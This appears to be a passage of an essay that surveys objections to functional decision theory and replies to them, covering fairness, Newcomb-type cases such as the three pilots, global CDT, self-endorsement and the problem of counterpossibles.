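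The distinction is harder to apply to transparent boxes. A two-boxer who finds box B empty is worse off because of what she would have done had she found it full, which from her perspective is also behaviour in a different situation. To call the transparent problem fair and Newcomb's Revenge unfair, Yudkowsky and Soares must treat seeing a full box and seeing an empty one as parts of one problem, but they give no rule for deciding what belongs to a problem.

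In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski agrees that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. He would replace the notion with a standard tool of game theory, a tree showing every situation a single player might reach, and compare whole policies over the tree. He says such a tree can't represent an unfair problem.

It seems possible, though, to draw a decision tree that contains both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge. If Newcomb's Revenge was likely enough, the best policy would be to two-box in both. An agent who chose by policy would therefore two-box, so she wouldn't do worse on average than a two-boxer. But the test guarantees her success because it evaluates policies by the prior, a standard that causal theorists reject for choosing acts.

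A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that FDT agents do better in practice because people constantly offer trust or power to others after judging their character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that such situations look like Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing except money, pleasure or years in prison, and that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other.

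### Changing what the agent wants

That reply draws on an alternative Schwarz offered in 2018. He accepted that situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have come up often in human evolution, but argued that evolution need not have favoured something like FDT as a result, because it could have changed people's preferences instead. A proud victim who would rather ruin her blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and CDT will endorse her refusal.

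Concern for others has the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and know that they reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Carl defects because that earns him $1,000 more whatever his twin does, so he and his twin each get $1,000. Fiona reasons that she and her twin will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates and each gets $1,000,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's.

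Whatever the twin does, defecting gains the agent $1,000 and costs the twin $1,000,000. A causal agent will cooperate if she cares about her twin's money more than a thousandth as much as her own. Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent who cares what happens to others.

Defenders of FDT reply that this changes the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for everything the agent values, so the dollar amounts already include any concern for the twin. Schwarz agrees that he is changing the problem, and says he is doing so deliberately. His proposal is about how to build agents who prosper, and it probably also explains much of how people behave. It doesn't help two purely selfish twins. He still thinks they should defect, although he later took back the word "insane" for FDT's advice in this case and called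 the case tricky.

### The three pilots

Caring about others doesn't help when everybody already wants the same thing. In November 2022 a reader asked Schwarz about an aircraft with three identical autopilots that steer by majority vote. Schwarz replaced the autopilots with three human pilots. They reason from the same data, though they aren't clones, and they all know this. Each votes either to carry on or to divert to the nearest airport. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected somebody on board.

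Intuitively, all three pilots should vote to carry on, and EDT recommends this too. CDT seems to recommend voting to divert, because each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Since the pilots all reason from the same data, a disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong, in which case the plane should land. All three can reason this way, so even a healthy crew would divert.

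Schwarz called this "at first glance, perplexing", and noted that it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up, though in 2018 he had written that such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. The case is also harder for CDT than a voting example in the FDT paper, where ten people each get $1,000,000 only if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. In that example, a causal agent will vote if she expects the other nine to, but a pilot who fully expects her colleagues to carry on still has a reason to vote for diverting.

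He might answer that real pilots value giving an honest judgment. He also said that the system is badly designed, and that it might be better to treat the parts of such a system as a single agent. But he acknowledged that this leaves open what an individual inside one should do.

### Right acts and good dispositions

MacAskill has a different explanation of why FDT can look successful. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he distinguishes a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) from a decision procedure (how an agent chooses). Checkmate wins a chess game, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and being kind to her friends than by calculating the consequences of every act.

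MacAskill finds several measures of success in the FDT paper. The most common is how much utility an agent will collect over her life if she follows a given theory. This tests decision procedures, but philosophers usually propose CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness. He adds that which procedure is best depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares write that anyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, but MacAskill would want to know more first. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT and took both boxes. If her neighbours burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed a different theory. In practice, nobody could carry out the calculations of any of these theories from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a human being is a collection of rough rules.

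He proposes a "global" version of CDT that keeps the valuable part of FDT, its focus on what sort of agent to be. Under global CDT, the right act, character, rule or belief is the one with the best expected effects. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because one is about an act and the other is about a sort of person.

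This covers most of ordinary life, where a good character brings better treatment from others. But global CDT still counts only effects. MacAskill says a cooperative character is best if, for example, the dilemmas repeat or other people can tell what you are like. In a single encounter with a twin in a sealed room, becoming more cooperative now won't make the twin cooperate, so global CDT gives a selfish agent no reason to be cooperative either.

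### Would each theory choose itself?

Demski accepts MacAskill's distinctions but thinks they make the case for FDT clearer. In his view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should pick the best acts. CDT doesn't meet this standard, because an agent who follows it and can choose how she will decide in later problems would choose FDT in many of the FDT paper's cases. An agent who already follows FDT would keep it. Demski also points out that global CDT can assess an algorithm's output for a given input. Judged that way, Left is the best output in Bomb, even though Right is the best act.

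The argument needs two qualifications. First, the theory a causal agent would install, which critics call "Son of CDT", differs slightly from FDT. It responds to predictions made after the agent installs it, because installing it can affect those, but ignores earlier ones. That is why the AI system in Soares's blackmail case sees no benefit in rewriting itself. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that, as far as they know, an FDT agent would want to keep her theory in *fair* problems. If somebody punished people for following FDT, she would have good reason to give it up.

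In a long online discussion about MIRI's research in 2019, two participants went further than the published papers do in considering how much it counts against CDT that its followers would choose to stop being CDT agents. One, who was fairly sympathetic to CDT, compared two attractive principles. The first, much like Guaranteed Payoffs, rules out acts that will certainly make things worse. The second is that the correct theory of rational choice shouldn't recommend adopting a procedure that chooses irrationally. No theory can satisfy both, since in cases like Bomb the procedure worth adopting in advance requires an act that certainly makes things worse. FDT violates the first principle and CDT violates the second. He found the first more compelling, and noted that few philosophers reject utilitarianism merely because utilitarians who calculate the consequences of each act do less good.

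The other participant, who defended FDT, answered that Son of CDT has the faults of both theories. Agents who follow it still perform acts that make things worse, and they get less than FDT agents when the relevant predictions were made before they adopted it. On this view, anyone who values anything more than her own method of deciding should prefer FDT. But a causal theorist doesn't have to defend Son of CDT as a standard of rational action. She regards it as a useful tool, and she can admit that it will sometimes make her act irrationally. I think the argument from self-endorsement is strong as an argument about which decision procedure to install, but fairly weak as one about which act is rational.

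### Are the two sides answering the same question?

The participant who favoured CDT suspected that the two sides are often answering different questions, since philosophers ask what makes a decision rational and people who work on AI ask what procedure to build. He didn't know of any supporter of CDT who wanted AI systems to act on it consistently. His opponent replied that MIRI's researchers also care mainly about what makes a decision rational, and that they study algorithms because writing one down shows what a criterion of rightness implies.

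*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers at MIRI and staff of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a different account of the disagreement. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI says that most decision theorists think "I am a physical object", whereas he and his colleagues think "I am an algorithm". He treats this as separate from the disputes over whether to evaluate choices causally or evidentially and whether to update on what one observes. Demski adds that you can't change your whole algorithm but should reason as though you controlled every instance of it. On this account, both sides ask "What should I do?" but disagree about what the "I" controls.

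The most recent attempt to reconcile CDT and FDT is Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), the post that defends taking Left in Bomb as loyalty to your past self. Schmied suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and that FDT is really about how to commit our future selves to irrational ones. He asks readers to commit now, in general terms, to whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms.

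Yudkowsky rejected the proposal in the same comments. He wrote that a causal agent who makes such a commitment becomes Son of CDT, and that FDT compares the possible outputs of one fixed algorithm, not different algorithms. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the difference. Schmied doesn't fully believe in his own compromise, and thinks that FDT's supporters are closer to the truth about which act is correct. The compromise would let a causal theorist accept much of FDT's advice about what sort of person to become, but FDT's supporters also want her to agree that taking Left is rational.

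## Does FDT give definite advice?

Both sides in the dispute over Bomb assume that an agent who follows FDT takes Left. That verdict depends on what would happen if the agent's decision function had a different output, and Schwarz and MacAskill doubt that FDT's supporters know how to work this out. If Schwarz and MacAskill are right, FDT often gives no advice.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

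If Fiona's decision function outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, she needs a counterpossible to consider two-boxing. In his referee report, Schwarz explained why he thinks the lack of a theory of counterpossibles is a serious problem.

Mathematicians make impossible suppositions whenever they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and then derive a larger one. In these proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose Fiona's function in fact outputs 1, which stands for one-boxing. If she supposes that it outputs 0, which stands for two-boxing, then 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. It follows that an empty box B contains a million dollars. Schwarz points out that, by the same kind of reasoning, it contains a round square.

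MacAskill reaches a similar result with an argument from physics in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine the nearest world in which a sum comes out differently, he imagines one without atoms or electrons, where nothing has value. Fiona would then find every option worthless except the one her function actually outputs, so FDT would approve of almost anything she was already going to do.

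Her probabilities also stop making sense. If one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Let *A* be the elementary axioms of arithmetic, which entail that Fiona's function *f* outputs 1. If she supposes that it outputs 0 but remains certain of the axioms, she has

$$P(A)=1,\qquad P(f=1)=0,\qquad\text{although } A \text{ entails } f=1 .$$

She could avoid this by giving up the axioms. But then she would no longer be sure that 0 and 1 are different numbers, and Schwarz thinks there would be no way to tell what follows.

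This bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the FDT paper that James Joyce's representation theorem for CDT is straightforward to adapt to FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Schwarz doubts the claim, because Joyce assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition. Joyce also assumes that, under the supposition of an act, the agent is certain that she performs it. FDT violates this assumption in the blackmail case, because if Fiona's function outputs refusal, she probably never gets the letter and so never refuses. A policy such as "refuse if threatened" can be true even of someone whom nobody threatens, so a functional theorist could try ranking policies instead of acts, but someone would then have to prove the new theorem.

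Schwarz also asks what else changes along with the supposed output. Say that FDT recommends paying a certain blackmailer and also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. When Fiona supposes that FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer, can she still assume that it recommends one-boxing? If she can't, she may pay because of what she would lose in Newcomb's problem by refusing, which has nothing to do with blackmail.

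He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't choose an easier supposition, that one is the kind of agent who would choose this act in this situation. Such agents could exist whether or not they follow FDT, so the supposition isn't impossible. It would also preserve much of FDT. You would still one-box, because a predictor who had studied your character would have predicted differently if your character had been different. The change would also avoid the objection from Procreation, since a difference in your character makes no difference to your father's. But it is less clear that you would cooperate with your twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because your twin's character is a separate fact from yours. That may be why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred to suppose something about the function that both twins share.

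Demski answers the point about coherence by citing logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. An agent who uses it needn't be certain of everything that follows from her beliefs, so she can be unsure of her own function's output without being unsure whether 0 = 1. This is a good but partial reply, because being unsure of an output is different from knowing what would happen if it changed. Demski says that logical induction has so far provided only a way of treating the output as evidence, much as EDT does, and EDT agrees with FDT on only some problems. He would consider the difficulty of defining counterfactuals about the output damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can.

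Demski also cites toy models. In one, called modal UDT, the agent is a deterministic program that reasons about what it can prove. It treats an output as possible if it can't prove that it won't produce that output, so it has several possible worlds to compare even though it will do only one thing. Demski admits that calling this FDT is a little awkward, because it doesn't use FDT's graphs. He also admits that models like it two-box in some problems where he would like them to one-box, such as one in which the agent can simulate the predictor. The decision trees he uses to define fairness avoid counterpossibles, but only because whoever draws the tree has already specified where each policy leads.

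Demski explains that the FDT paper is so unspecific partly by design, because MIRI's researchers intended "FDT" as an umbrella term for theories like theirs. That is a fair explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claims that FDT outperforms CDT, since only a particular theory under the umbrella could do that.

### Predictors who go by nationality

MacAskill next objects that a predictor need not run anything like your algorithm. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how you chose in the past, or have painted a box your favourite colour. She doesn't have to be very accurate either. With the usual sums of money, EDT recommends one-boxing against any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. Most ways of achieving this involve no model of your reasoning, so FDT would treat the connection between your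 choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet MacAskill says the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

Vaniver and several other commenters accept that FDT recommends two-boxing here and think this is correct, because deciding to take one box won't make you Scottish. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that even EDT might recommend two-boxing, since if the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an Englishman who takes one box has no chance of the million.

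That weakens the example, since people generally know their own nationality and MacAskill needs a trait that the agent doesn't know she has. With such a trait, EDT recommends one-boxing and FDT two-boxing, the same split that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted in the smoking lesion case, so their defenders are being consistent. But their position also means that FDT gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem as people usually state it, because the usual statement leaves out how the predictor works.

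Demski is less sure that nationality is irrelevant. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, that you are one of them, and that the tale is part of why you two-box. If you were to choose differently, he suggests, those other readers might choose differently too, and this might affect what the predictor expects of Scots. He thinks the effect may be too small to change her prediction. But very little is needed. Let *P*₁ be the probability that box B is full if your function outputs one-boxing, and *P*₂ the probability if it outputs two-boxing. FDT recommends one-boxing when

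$$(P_1-P_2)\times \$1{,}000{,}000 > \$1{,}000,$$

that is, when the difference is more than a tenth of a percentage point. Vaniver's answer implies that the difference is zero, whereas Demski's story leaves open whether it is above or below the threshold. Neither has a method for calculating it, so two people who know FDT well can't settle what it recommends.

Soares extends FDT to fairly crude predictors by distinguishing a whole person from the simple procedure she uses for a simple problem. Hardly anyone could predict what picture you will draw, but many people could tell whether you will one-box, because that choice takes only a small part of your reasoning. Soares counts a predictor who has worked out what that part will do as having run your algorithm. This covers many more cases than perfect simulation does, though not the nationality predictor. It applies best to people like Soares,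 who have settled on a rule. He grants that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem draws on much more of her thinking, so a simple model may have little to do with how she actually decides.

In his recent essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers this a bigger problem for FDT than Bomb. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines subjunctive dependence for several implementations of the *same* function, but he objects that a realistic predictor would run, at best, a similar one. He thinks there is no fact about what the similar function would output in the impossible case where yours gave a different output.

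He then tries to repair the theory. Fiona could ask how rich she would expect to be on learning that her algorithm one-boxes. But this is a form of EDT, and it would stop her smoking in the lesion case, because learning that her algorithm smokes would be evidence that she has the lesion. She could instead count only what she learns about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But an algorithm might check whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damage her health and make her more likely to smoke. Abstaining would then be evidence that this algorithm hadn't harmed her, so she would again give up smoking with no benefit to her health. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that doesn't reduce to how often they agree, and he can't imagine what it would be.

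One reader replied that an agent can often *deduce* what another program will do, without any measure of similarity. For example, twins might be computer programs written in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. One twin can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. She infers that her twin will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, so she cooperates.

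This answers the claim that FDT never gives definite advice. But it works only where a proof connects the two programs, which excludes nearly all human predictors. It also works only while the agent doesn't know what she will do. Once she has proved that she will cooperate, assuming that she defects contradicts what she has proved, so she again has to reason about an impossibility, like Schwarz's round square.

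### From lesion to predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point between cases with a lesion and cases with a predictor. If a physical process, like the lesion, makes people likely to one-box and also puts money in the box, FDT recommends two-boxing, because nobody is predicting anything. If another agent instead looks at the process, sees that it will make you one-box, and puts the money in herself, FDT's supporters will presumably want you to one-box. MacAskill questions why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent, who could be very simple and barely understand what she is doing. One could also make the process itself more like a mind through a series of tiny physical changes, and he finds it implausible that any one of them should reverse the right choice.

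Vaniver denies that the onlooker changes anything, since the process she looks at is still a cause of your decision and not a result of it. Vaniver also replies that any rule for picking the best option can change its advice abruptly. If one hotel's price rises in tiny steps, at some point you switch to the other. Demski adds that CDT will also reverse its advice after a tiny change in how likely you think one causal structure is.

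These replies leave part of the objection unanswered. At the point where your preference switches from one hotel to another, the two are equally good, so picking the wrong one makes almost no difference. If a process either runs your function or doesn't, the two options are never equally good. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 when there is no dependence, and a tiny change can make one-boxing better by $979,000, its advantage under full dependence with a 99% accurate predictor. If dependence comes in degrees, one-boxing's advantage rises smoothly from negative to positive, and the comparison with hotels works. The comparison therefore needs a graded account of dependence, which FDT's supporters don't have yet.

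### Two calculators

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs, which the objections so far have assumed. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that whether the algorithm is the same depends on how we read the displays, not on anything physical about the machines. The same would be true of you and a predictor's simulation of you, so under FDT you should one-box on one reading of the simulation and two-box on another.

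A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that they match once you relabel the outputs, and that this is all FDT needs. Even if the simulation answers in French, you still do better if you output "one-box" and it outputs "une boîte". This seems right. A functional theorist can say that if our calculator showed a different number, the foreign one would show that number with the sign reversed, and she doesn't have to decide whether the algorithms are "really" the same.

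MacAskill's other worry, about too many matches, is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match Fiona's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation mustn't allow this, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He wants one anyway, because he thinks whether a creature is suffering depends on what it computes.

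A reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog recommended the philosopher David Chalmers's approach, which compares the internal workings of two systems as well as their outputs. By that standard, the reader argued, the economy would more or less have to contain a full simulation of a human brain to match one. That would rule out accidental matches for a whole brain. But Soares wants the relevant algorithm to be a small fragment of a person, so that crude predictors can run it, and the smaller the fragment, the more things will match it by accident.

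*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog by a published decision theorist, turns the idea of isomorphism into a version of FDT that does without counterpossibles. Two functions *f* and *g* are isomorphic if there is a relabelling σ of the inputs and a relabelling τ of the outputs such that

$$g(\sigma(x))=\tau(f(x)).$$

For the calculators, σ changes nothing and τ reverses the sign. The match can be partial, and it can treat all the different ways of doing something, such as taking two boxes, as the same. A pragmatic agent starts from what CDT recommends. She then looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and other things, and departs from CDT only if she finds one she can exploit. The economy gives her no reason to depart from CDT, because nobody has found an exploitable match between it and anyone's brain.

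This agent's choice changes as the predictor improves. She two-boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality, and usually against a shrewd judge of character. She one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she one-boxes inside it and two-boxes outside. The post presents these changes as correct responses to what she can exploit.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is more definite than anything in the FDT paper, but its formula doesn't settle every case by itself. Take a predictor who tests for a gene that goes with two-boxing in 99.9% of people. The pragmatic agent two-boxes because the gene wouldn't change with her decision. But if the gene went with two-boxing in *everyone*, relabelling choices as genes would satisfy the formula as well as a simulation does. To exclude the relabelling, she must already know what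 would change if she decided differently, which is the question counterpossibles were meant to answer. The post acknowledges that the method relies on human judgment to identify such facts, and asks for objections on this point.

Formal work has gone further where agents can read each other's programs. The post cites game theory research that began with programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues built programs that can cooperate even when their code differs. The results are precise for software, but a human predictor doesn't have your source code.

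### Does CDT have the same problem?

Demski's most ambitious reply is that causal theorists face the difficulty too. He originally argued that physics is mathematics. If the universe is a mathematical structure, then supposing that something in it had happened differently is supposing a mathematical falsehood, so Carl needs counterpossibles as much as Fiona does.

Another commenter answered that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still make valid causal suppositions about it. To find out what would happen if a planet were somewhere else, you change its position in the model and run the equations forward. The change may break a law of physics, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, conceding that "physics is math" is not enough to show that everyone needs logical counterfactuals.

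Demski has two other arguments. One, taken from Yudkowsky, is that Carl also needs to be given a graph of what depends on what, so CDT is as incomplete as FDT. He grants that people may find it easier to believe in a method for learning causes, but he questions this with the example of a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. A causal theorist can answer that an experiment would correct the robot, because interfering with one computer doesn't affect the other. No comparable experiment can show what would happen if a function had a different output.

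The other argument concerns agents who can predict themselves. EDT evaluates an act by the probability of each outcome given that act, which requires dividing by zero if an agent has proved that she won't perform it. Demski thinks any theory for agents who are computer programs must deal with this somehow. This is a real problem for EDT, but Carl can still calculate what an act he is certain he won't perform would cause, provided he has a theory of causal suppositions.

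Causal theorists do disagree about what that theory should be. Schwarz notes that if FDT were only a claim about what would happen if you took one box, it would be a special case of CDT as Gibbard, Harper and Joyce understand it. He rejects that claim because, if box B is empty and nothing you do affects it, the natural answer is that you would get an empty box. He allows that, with a very reliable predictor, you can also read the question so that "you would get a million" is true. So even the ordinary suppositions that CDT relies on can be ambiguous.

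Counterfactuals are even harder to handle in a deterministic world, where standard theories must give up either a law of nature or the actual past. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) proposes a theory that keeps both. Schwarz explains why he is unconvinced in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Sandgren and Williamson propose a revised CDT for agents whose choices are predetermined. Solomon doubts that their version recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

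CDT is therefore also incomplete, but less so than FDT. The suppositions it uses involve no contradiction, and its supporters are choosing among several worked-out accounts of them. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, those accounts agree that the agent's choice would not change the contents of the box. FDT's supporters have exact answers for copies of the agent and for some programs, but no agreed account for the human predictors in most of their examples.
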